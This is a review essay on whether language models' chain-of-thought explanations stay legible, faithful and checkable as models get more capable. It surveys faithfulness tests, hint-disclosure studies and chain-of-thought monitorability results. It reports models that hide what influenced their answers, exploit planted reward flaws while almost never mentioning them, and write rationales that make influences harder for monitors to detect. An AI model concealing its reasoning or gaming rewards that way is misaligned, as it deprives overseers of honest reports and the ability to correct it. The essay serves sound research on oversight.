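# Whether language models' explanations keep pace with their ability to solve problems

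## What counts as a good explanation, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting very large amounts of existing text. The strongest models now solve problems in mathematics, science and programming that few people can solve. They usually give steps or an argument along with the answer. A reader who could not have found the answer, to a difficult integral for example, has to decide whether to believe it based mostly on that text. Researchers have asked in several quite different ways whether such text becomes a better or worse guide as models become better at solving problems, partly because they mean different things by a good explanation.

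### What training rewards

A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Writing out the reasoning helps because a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. The model can therefore use each written step to work out the next, and with enough steps it reaches answers that it could not have produced in one go. According to Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Nye and colleagues called the technique a scratchpad in 2021, and Wei and colleagues introduced the name "chain of thought" a year later.

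At first, users had to ask a model for a chain of thought. A reasoning model writes a long one unprompted because its developers trained it to, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes this as the main way developers now train reasoning traces.

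When training rewards only the final answer, two attempts that reach the same correct number earn the same reward, even if one is a tidy derivation and the other a page of half-words. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that this is an advantage for safety, because training that leaves the written reasoning unsupervised puts no direct pressure on it to conceal bad intentions. By the same argument, such training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to be clear.

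Training can still affect how a model writes indirectly, because it strengthens any writing habit that happens to raise the rate of correct answers, whatever the effect on the reader. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports something like this from work at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. A model rewarded only for correct answers began to solve each question several times within one solution, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible but still ended in the right number.

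### Four properties that come apart

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 210, and the reader can add and multiply but has never seen a formula for such sums. Here are four correct solutions.

| Name | Text | Easy to follow | All the reasoning there | True to how the model got it | Checkable by this reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | "Pair 1 with 20, 2 with 19, and so on. Ten pairs of 21 make 210." | yes | yes | no | yes |
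| Bare answer | "Adding the numbers gives 210." | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shorthand | "nd+nd 21, x hf 20, ccx" | no | yes | yes | no |
| Formula | "The first n whole numbers sum to n(n + 1)/2, so 20 × 21/2 = 210." | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose an answer key was accidentally included in the prompt for the pairing case, and the model copied 210 from it and then wrote the argument. In the other three cases, the model reached its answer the way it described.

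**Legibility** is how well a reader can follow a text and spot its errors. The shorthand solution is not legible because our reader can't follow it. It adds the first and last numbers to get 21, multiplies by half of 20, and gives the result in Roman numerals. The formula solution meets only the first part of the definition, because our reader can follow every word but could not spot a mistake.

**Coverage** is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The term comes from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which scores coverage and legibility separately, each from 0 to 4. In the paper's examples, a complete derivation in German in reply to an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a solution that jumps straight to the square root of 25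 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

**Faithfulness** is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. The pairing solution has none, and nobody could tell from the text. Emmons and colleagues argue that researchers cannot measure this property directly at all, because they lack a way to interpret a model's internal computation fully as a reasoning process. They can only probe it from outside. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an overview of how developers report on reasoning traces, list three ways in which faithfulness can fail, each with its own probe:

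- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it. Testers plant a cue that sways the answer and look for an admission in the text.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not reflect that computation. Testers alter the written steps and watch whether the answer suffers as it should.
- The model carries information in its exact choice of words, hidden from an ordinary reader. Testers paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

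No single test catches all three, so a good score on one of them is compatible with failure on another.

**Checkability** involves a prover, the model that writes a solution, and a verifier, usually a weaker model, that judges whether the solution is correct. For a problem x and a solution z, the verifier's verdict v(x, z) is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. Kirchner and colleagues borrow two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs.

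- Completeness: for every x, the helpful prover's solution z is correct and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x, and for every prover from the same family of models, if its solution z is incorrect then v(x, z) = 0.

The formula solution fails on soundness because our reader would have accepted the wrong formula n(n − 1)/2, with its answer of 190, just as readily. Strictly, then, checkability is a property of a prover and a verifier together, and a single text is only a sample of what the prover could have written. Neural networks never meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts the prover's correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones from a limited set of attacks.

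The unfaithful solution is the only checkable one of the four. Someone who wants to know whether 210 is right can use its pairing argument regardless of where the argument came from. Kirchner and colleagues compare such texts to published court opinions, which have to support the ruling. But the same solution is the worst of the four for someone who wants to know whether the model is copying from answer keys.

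### Three measurements under one name

Researchers do not agree on how to measure legibility, as Roytburg and colleagues complain. Kirchner and colleagues gave paid contractors 45 seconds per solution and recorded how often they correctly judged whether it was right. Emmons and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate whether a person could follow the text, so confused or mistaken reasoning can still get full marks if it is understandable. Roytburg and colleagues measure **transfer utility**, which is how much seeing part of a stronger model's reasoning improves a weaker model's accuracy. They show the weaker model longer and longer portions of a reasoning trace, record after each whether it reaches the right answer, and average the results over the whole length. They argue for this measure partly because a one-line trace such as "the answer is 5" scores very well on any measure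 of brevity but gives a weaker model no reasoning to build on.

Different evaluations can give the same model very different results. In Emmons and colleagues' evaluation, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. In Roytburg and colleagues' evaluation, it had the highest accuracy of twelve models but ranked eleventh for average transfer utility. The comparison is loose because the two evaluations shared only one test set, a collection of graduate-level science questions. Still, the results are compatible, because a trace can contain nothing confusing and also leave gaps that a small model cannot fill.

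The high coverage scores also depend on the rater. When Emmons and colleagues tested their rater on traces with scrambled text or important steps removed, it gave those traces lower scores. But they acknowledge that the steps a trace can skip without penalty depend on the rater's own ability. A strong rater may not penalize a trace for skipping a step that a human reader would need, and this seems likely to matter more as the problems get harder.

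They also score only traces from difficult tasks that the model solved correctly. On an easy task, the trace may have no bearing on the answer. On a failed task, the model is sometimes confused, so including those traces would mix its general ability into the score. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to learn whether successful reasoning is visible, but the reader with the integral cannot set wrong solutions aside beforehand. Kirchner's contractors are closer to that reader because they saw both correct and incorrect solutions.

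### Working and presented solution

Reasoning models work through a problem in a chain of thought and then present a solution to the reader, much as a mathematician uses scrap paper before publishing a proof. De Varda, a researcher quoted by MIT News, says of the tokens in the chain of thought that it is "as if they were talking to themselves". Many commercial products show only a summary of the chain of thought, which is why Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models and Emmons and colleagues tested only models whose internal traces they could read. OpenAI hid the chain of thought when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki writes that this was mainly to protect the chain of thought from pressure to look good.

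In Kirchner's experiments, a single text had to both help the model find the answer and convince a reader. Training that text to be checkable lowered accuracy compared with training for correctness alone, a loss known as the **legibility tax**. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the tax would shrink if one model solved the problem without having to make its working easy to check, and a second model turned that working into a proof.

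Explanations can get worse in a model's chain of thought while getting better in its final answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest flagship model, a second model acts as a monitor and tries to infer facts about what Astra did. In one set of health questions, the testers introduced something that could sway the answer. Astra's chain of thought tended to give a rationale that looked independent of this influence, which made the influence harder to detect there than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Whether explanation seems to have improved therefore depends on which of the two is read.

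### Two expectations

One might expect explanation to improve with ability because explaining is part of competence. A person who understands a proof knows which steps are essential and can usually say what would fail without them. Models also learn from textbooks and published proofs, so as they get better at mathematics, they should also get better at writing it the way people do. Emmons and colleagues also argue that on a sufficiently hard task, a model's written working is a necessary part of the computation, so its reasoning has to appear there.

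Consistent with this, all five reasoning models they tested scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. Davies and Bearman add that Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning when it audits its own models, though less in the more powerful ones. That is encouraging, but it is a developer's internal measurement, and companies measure faithfulness too differently for their results to be compared.

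Stronger solvers might instead explain less well, because experts skip steps. A stronger model can solve more without writing out its reasoning, and what it does write may assume knowledge that a weaker reader lacks. OpenAI reports that Astra, when prevented from writing any reasoning, completes many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Pachocki describes the same trend in general terms. Among the twelve models of Roytburg and colleagues, higher accuracy went with lower average transfer utility, at a correlation of −0.39, and controlling for the length of the traces hardly changed it. The relationship is weak and has many exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility.

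These expectations conflict less than they seem to. The argument from competence is most convincing for the solution a model presents when asked for an explanation, and the argument from skipped steps is most convincing for the working the model writes to reach a solution. A model that can explain well may not do so in text that its training didn't reward for being an explanation.

### What "more capable" can mean

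A claim that explanations get better or worse as models become more capable also depends on what has increased. It may be model size, the amount of training, the length of the reasoning, or the difficulty of the problems.

The oldest of these comparisons is between larger and smaller models. Researchers call it **inverse scaling** when larger models do worse on some measure. Roytburg and colleagues' rankings show little effect of size within model families. For average transfer utility, the larger GPT-OSS model ranked two places below the smaller one and the larger Gemma 3 model ranked one place below, while Qwen3-8B ranked one place above Qwen3-4B. Kirchner's correctness-only model stayed the same size throughout training, but its solutions became harder to judge as training went on.

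In the Astra report, OpenAI measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behavior from the information it is given. Two ways of making a model more capable had opposite effects on this measure. Monitorability generally rose when models reasoned for longer, but it was lower overall for Astra than for its predecessor, Sol, on the same tests. Astra scored below Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths, though the gap was narrower for long chains. Much of the overall difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so.

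Difficulty complicates the measurement of explanations because it depends on the model solving the problem. A hard problem forces a model to write out its reasoning, which should make the text more informative. A much stronger model may not find the same problem hard, so its text may play little part in reaching the answer. An experiment that uses the same problems as models improve therefore changes both the models' ability and their need to write out their reasoning.

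## Whether larger models rely less on the reasoning they write

The claim that explanations become less faithful as models grow comes mostly from one set of experiments at Anthropic. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared models with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A model with 175 billion parameters was less likely than one with 13 billion to change its answer after writing out its reasoning, and they took this as a sign that its reasoning was less faithful. Later work supports this observation more strongly than it supports their interpretation.

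### Four ways to disturb a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues could not see how a model reached its answers, so they changed its written reasoning in four ways and checked whether the answer changed. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including an easy and a harder set of grade-school science questions (ARC), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from China's civil service exam (LogiQA). For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, and then asked the model for the most likely answer.

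- **Early answering.** They cut the chain off after each sentence, starting with no sentences at all, and asked for an answer at every point. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four probably did not affect its choice.
- **Added mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The altered sentence put 20% in place of 24%. The model went on to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%, and since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%. It had followed the faulty sentence even though the right figure was still in the question.
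- **Paraphrase.** A model that could not see the question reworded the chain. If the exact choice of words carried hidden information, accuracy should fall.
- **Filler.** They replaced the chain with rows of dots, which should help as much as words if the model only needs the extra computation.

Rewording the text hardly changed accuracy and the dots gave no benefit, so these models were probably not encoding hidden information in the wording or using the extra tokens for unwritten computation. The effects of cutting the chain and adding mistakes varied a great deal between tasks. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on each ARC set.

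Written reasoning can change a model's answer without improving it. The model's answers depended more strongly on the chain of reasoning for LogiQA than for any other task except AQuA, but writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one percentage point.

### The turning point at 13 billion parameters

To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used only the most extreme case of early answering, in which they removed the whole chain of thought and measured the share of questions on which the model's answer stayed the same. They chose this measure to save computation, and justified it by showing that it predicted the results of the fuller tests well, including how the tasks ranked.

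They applied it to a single family of models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion model did, and on most tasks the rate of changed answers fell steadily between those sizes. On six tasks, the 13-billion model relied on its reasoning most, changing its answer more often than any other model, including the smaller ones. Plotted against size, the same-answer rate therefore forms a V with its lowest point at 13 billion parameters.

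Lanham and colleagues explain each arm of the V differently. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, perhaps because they were not yet able to use one. A much larger model may be able to work out the answer before it writes its first word, so the chain adds little. If this is right, a model's reliance on its chain depends on how hard the question is for that model, and 13 billion parameters is not a special threshold.

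Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to give the sum itself instead of choosing from options. They left out the two smallest models, which did not reliably return a whole number. On every version of the task, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning. Models of any given size were also more likely to do so when the sums were easier. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks.

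### Models that favor a letter

The left arm of the V may simply reflect weak models that answer "A" to every question, and so give the same answer with and without reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) found models that came close to this. In one of the eight test sets, TruthfulQA, the correct option is always A. The smallest model they tested, with 70 million parameters, scored 100% on it without reasoning. When they shuffled the options, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

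Anthropic did not offer its older models in a range of sizes, so Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment on three open families. These were Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 together with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion). For a model M and a set of questions D, the original score is

U(M, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[NoCoT(M, x) = CoT(M, x)]

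Here NoCoT and CoT are the model's answers to question x without and with a chain of thought, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. To estimate how much of this agreement comes from a fondness for certain letters, they shuffled the options of each question to get a new version x′ and asked again, without a chain of thought both times:

N(M, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[NoCoT(M, x) = NoCoT(M, x′)]

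This is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter even though the options have moved. The normalized score is U/N.

The following numbers are invented. Three models each answer 100 questions with four options.

| Invented model | Same answer with and without reasoning (U) | Same letter after shuffling (N) | Normalized score (U/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
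| Medium | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.50 |

The small model mostly chooses by letter, so shuffling the options rarely changes the letter it picks. The large model chooses by content, so its letter changes when its preferred option moves, and its letters before and after shuffling match only about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance with four options. The small and large models have identical raw scores, and the middle model's is lower, but the normalized scores rise with size. A normalized score of 1 means that the model agrees with itself no more than its letter habits would predict. The score is a ratio rather than a percentage, so a capable model can easily score above 1.

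The Pythia models' scores formed a V with its low point at 1 billion parameters, and normalization made it much shallower. These models never did reliably better than guessing across the benchmarks, so the V can hardly have come from an ability to do without written reasoning. For Llama 2, both the raw and normalized scores rose with size. In the models that Bentham and colleagues could test, the fall in scores among smaller models was therefore largely an artifact, while the rise among larger ones was not. It is unknown whether Anthropic's small models also favored certain answer letters.

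The Llama 2 results also vary by task in a way that fits the proposed mechanism. On the easy ARC questions, the raw same-answer rate rose from 76% at 7 billion parameters to 83% at 13 billion and 92% at 70 billion. On AQuA's algebra problems, it fell from 46% to 40% and then 39%. These problems were still hard enough for the largest model to need its written reasoning, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 35%. The addition results fit the mechanism less clearly. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on both two-digit and three-digit sums, whereas the mechanism would suggest a peak at a smaller size for the easier sums. Three sizes may be too few to show such a difference.

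Bentham and colleagues then compared the scores with accuracy using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. The raw score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025), while the normalized score had a strong one (R² = 0.74). They doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy measures faithfulness, and they object to the implication that a model must be less faithful because it is more accurate.

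Arithmetic supports their objection. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without reasoning and a share b correctly with it, then it must give the same, correct answer both times on a share of at least a + b − 1. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got about 92% of the easy ARC questions right either way, so its same-answer rate could not have been below 84%, however honest its written reasoning was.

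### Unnecessary or unfaithful

If a model gives the same answer without writing out its reasoning, it did not need to write the reasoning down, but that doesn't show the reasoning was false. For example, a model that uses the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to 20 gets 210 whether or not it writes the formula down. If it writes down the formula it used, its explanation is true.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after the answer was settled can still be faithful. They argue that when the text did not influence the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to be accurate. That worry is reasonable, but the test does not show that the reasoning is untrue. Nor does a changed answer prove that the reasoning is faithful, since a careless slip in the text can also change the answer. How often the model gives the same answer without reasoning is best understood as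 a measure of how well it can do without the text.

One way around the problem is to use a task that none of the tested models can do without writing. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave open models a puzzle with four lettered items in four boxes and a list of swaps. With four or more swaps, even the capable models scored at chance, one in 24, when they could not write the steps. When allowed to write, the models wrote out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and checked whether the model's final answer followed from the wrong one.

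Larger models relied on their text more on this task. Among the Qwen3 models, the answer followed the altered step 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. Small models often lose track of the boxes anyway, which accounts for part of the difference. But when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to that point, the rate for the post-trained Qwen3 models still rose from 44% to nearly 100%.

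This is compatible with the decline that Lanham and colleagues found, and results on the two-swap puzzles suggest why. Without writing any steps, the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model solved 9% of them and the largest solved 58%. Larger models were starting to solve the easiest puzzles in a single pass, and a big enough model might do the same with four or eight swaps. Xin's study is a preprint by one independent researcher on an artificial task, and its largest model is small by current standards. The reliance it found is also not wholly reassuring, because models returned to the correct arrangement in at most 6% of cases, although the prompt contained everything they needed to notice the error.

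Text that a model doesn't need can still mislead, for example if it reads like open-minded deliberation when the answer is already settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They predicted each model's final answer from different points in its chain of thought using three methods: forcing the model to answer at once, applying a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity), and having another model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

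On exam questions that mostly require recall, forced answers and probes often gave the final answer from the start, long before the model that read the text could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more closely together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap as the difference in how the probe's accuracy and the reading model's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. They also tested smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on the exam questions. The probe could generally identify the final answer earlier in larger models, although those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

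They call the text that follows such an early commitment "performative". The label may be too harsh in some cases, because a writer who gives reasons before a conclusion also makes the reader wait for the answer. The doubt expressed in the responses also did not often seem fake, since backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply.

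On a fixed set of questions, larger models tend to rely less on their written reasoning, but they still depend on it for questions near the limit of their ability. Studies that use different questions will therefore reach different conclusions about the effect of size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports conflicting findings, which it attributes to differences in methods and models. Size may matter even less for whether a model mentions using a planted hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) compared twelve models and found that this depended more on training method and model family than on size.

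### More samples from the same model

A model can also become more accurate at a fixed size if it spends more computation on each question. A common method is to sample several chains of thought for the same question and take the most frequent answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) applied the early-answering probe to this method. Four models solved 100 grade-school math problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples per problem. Mehta also asked for the number alone and compared it with the answer at the end of each chain. The score runs in the opposite direction to U above, so a higher score means that reasoning changed the answer more often.

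| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Share of chains whose answer differed from the direct one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of extra samples on faithfulness depends on the model, and highlights Claude Opus 4.5, whose score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. He suggests that having to produce several chains makes this model overthink and abandon correct answers.

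That explanation is hard to accept. The model generates each chain separately and can't see the others, and the direct question is the same however many chains there are. Voting changes which answer wins, but it does nothing to the individual chains that the probe scores. The average should therefore stay about the same at 1, 5 and 20 samples, as it roughly does for the other three models. A jump as large as Claude's more likely came from something in the procedure, such as a change in the service or a script that misread some of the answers. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, so some results may be missing. The accompanying fall in accuracy was well within the range of chance. (The paper also reports the result on size from 2023 the wrong way round, as higher faithfulness in larger models.)

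The single-sample results are more useful. DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 98 of the 100 problems with reasoning, and 44 of those 100 answers differed from the ones it gave without reasoning. Unless the script misread some answers, at least 42 of the direct answers were wrong. A strong model at the start of 2026 therefore still needed to write out the steps for a good part of a grade-school test. The share may well be lower for newer models such as Astra, which can do more without writing.

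### Citations that improve with size

A second study from 2026 reports that faithfulness rises with model size, but it uses "faithfulness" to mean a different property. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six small models to answer questions about tables. The models write their reasoning as a list of steps and, after each one, cite the row and column of the table cells that are supposed to support it, so a reader can check the step.

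The models first learned the format by imitating worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for answering correctly, for citing cells that exist, for not citing too many, and above all for citing cells that support each step. A separate small language model scored support by estimating the probability that the contents of the cited cells implied the step. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call the average of these scores over all steps "faithfulness".

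| Model | Support after imitation only | Support after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.149 | 0.847 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.213 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.234 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.269 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.288 | 0.972 |

The score rises with size in both families, and training affects it far more than size does. But the score measures how well the steps match the table, whereas the early-answering probe tests whether the steps affected the answer. A model could choose its answer first, then find cells that fit it, and still get the maximum score for support.

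In one experiment, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed support from the reward, and the support score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.977 to 0.117. Its answers did not get worse, and their word overlap with the reference answers rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635. The model evidently did not need well-supported steps to find its answers.

The support score comes closer to measuring checkability, meaning whether a reader can verify what the model wrote, but it covers only part of what a reader would want to check. Each step may follow from its cells while the list leaves out how the steps lead to the answer, and some of the models ended up writing a single step per question. The same scorer also supplied both the training reward and the final grade, so the models may have learned to write what that particular scorer rewards. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this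 and call for human evaluation. All six models also have well under 13 billion parameters, and in the 2023 experiments reliance on written reasoning was still growing up to that size on most tasks. None of the measures here could have detected a decline that begins only in larger models.

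## Whether reasoning models admit what influenced their answers

In the experiments on model size, researchers altered the written reasoning and observed the effect on the answer. The hint test instead adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model admits in its reasoning that it used the hint. This test suits cases like the pairing solution to the sum from 1 to 20, where a tidy argument concealed that the model had copied 210 from an answer key.

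### Counting admissions

A tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the tester assumes that the hint caused the switch and checks whether the model acknowledges this in its chain of thought.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to an option the model did not choose the first time.

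| Answer once the hint is there | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 60 |
| The hinted option | 30 |
| One of the two other options | 10 |

Only the 30 questions in the middle row count toward the disclosure rate. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 9 of them, the rate is 9/30, or 30%. But models also change their answers for no particular reason. Ten answers moved to the two unhinted options, about five to each, so perhaps five of the 30 would have moved to the hinted option even without the hint. Excluding those five gives a corrected rate of 9/25, or 36%.

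The rate therefore covers only the cases where a model followed the cue, which are usually a minority. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue even then. As a model becomes harder to mislead, there are fewer cases to count, and those may not be typical of how it reasons.

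The correction for chance also has a weakness, because it assumes that accidental changes of answer spread evenly over the options. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, demonstrated this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 graduate-level science questions twice, with no hint either time. Of the 52 questions that the model got wrong at first, it got 16 right on the second attempt. If a hint had pointed to the right answer, a tester could have counted those 16 as cases of concealed influence. Hints that point to a wrong answer should cause fewer such errors, because a model that answers a question again tends to move toward the right answer.

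### Disclosure at Anthropic in 2025

The best-known results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, along with an older non-reasoning model from each developer. They used six kinds of hint:

- a user's or professor's opinion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
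- a black square marking the right option in a series of worked examples
- an answer in the question's metadata
- grading code that reveals the expected answer
- a note telling the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the answer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged across the hints. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models did not omit it simply for lack of space.

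Chen and colleagues drew their questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and the harder GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In relative terms, Claude's disclosure rate was 44% lower on GPQA than on MMLU, and DeepSeek-R1's was 32% lower. The researchers took this as a sign that monitoring may work less well on harder tasks.

They also tracked disclosure during outcome-based reinforcement learning. It first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then leveled off at 28% and 20%, respectively. Rewarding correct answers therefore increased disclosure for a while, even though disclosure itself was not rewarded. A plausible reason is that training taught the model to use its chain of thought more, so more of what influenced its answers appeared there.

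In another experiment, they trained models in environments where a planted flaw let the model collect the reward without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Reasoning models still did better than the models they replaced. Meek and colleagues found the same, with the largest differences on a cue that offered unethically obtained information. On that cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.8 above DeepSeek-V3.

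### Twelve open models

Two reasoning models are too few to show whether disclosure changes with ability. Young's *Lie to Me* extended the test to twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 300 MMLU questions and 198 from GPQA, adapted the six kinds of hint, and always pointed them to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases that a judge could assess from the text, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

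How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They did so in 78–79% of cases when the answer came from a grading system or an unauthorized database, 54% when it was a professor's opinion and only 36% when it was supposedly their own earlier answer. Young suggests that training has made models more likely to discuss rule-breaking than to admit deference.

Model size explained very little of the variation in these rates. Some of the models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so Young compared the rates with the number of active parameters and found an R² of 0.07. GPT-OSS-120B, with about 5 billion active parameters, reached 84.9%. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion active parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%, a difference Young attributes to training.

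Disclosure showed no clear relationship with model size, but it tended to be higher in more accurate models. Young's tables imply a correlation of about 0.69 between disclosure and accuracy on questions without a hint. The six most accurate models all acknowledged the hint in at least 68% of cases, and of the other six only OLMo-3.1-32B-Think did. This is some evidence against the idea that better solvers are less candid, but twelve models from nine families are too few to establish much. The more accurate models may also have had better training in general, and each model was judged on its own set of lapses.

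### How much depends on the judge

To stay close to the method of Chen and colleagues, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain of thought "acknowledges" a hint. He asked it whether the text presented the answer as depending on the hint. He also tried a cheaper procedure, in which a program counted any chain containing a phrase such as "professor suggested" as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three other models voted on the rest. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares the two procedures on the same 10,276 cases. The disclosure rate was 82.6% with the cheaper procedure and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.

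| Model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Under the cheaper procedure, the gap between QwQ and the larger OLMo model shrinks from 25 points to 5. The two OLMo models change places, so even the direction of a size effect within one family depends on the judge. *Lie to Me* describes the ranking of models as stable, but the companion paper shows Qwen3.5-27B falling from first place to seventh when Claude does the judging. The link with accuracy holds up better. It comes to about 0.75 under the cheaper procedure. (The phrase search on its own is harder to assess, because the paper's breakdown by model gives it 74.4%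 and the breakdown by hint type works out at about 82%.)

About two-thirds of the gap between the two overall rates comes from cases with the professor hint. The cheaper procedure found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of those cases, and Claude found one in 53.9%. In a typical disputed chain, the model notes that the professor suggested B, then says that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as a mention, but Claude does not, because the text presents the agreement with the professor as a coincidence.

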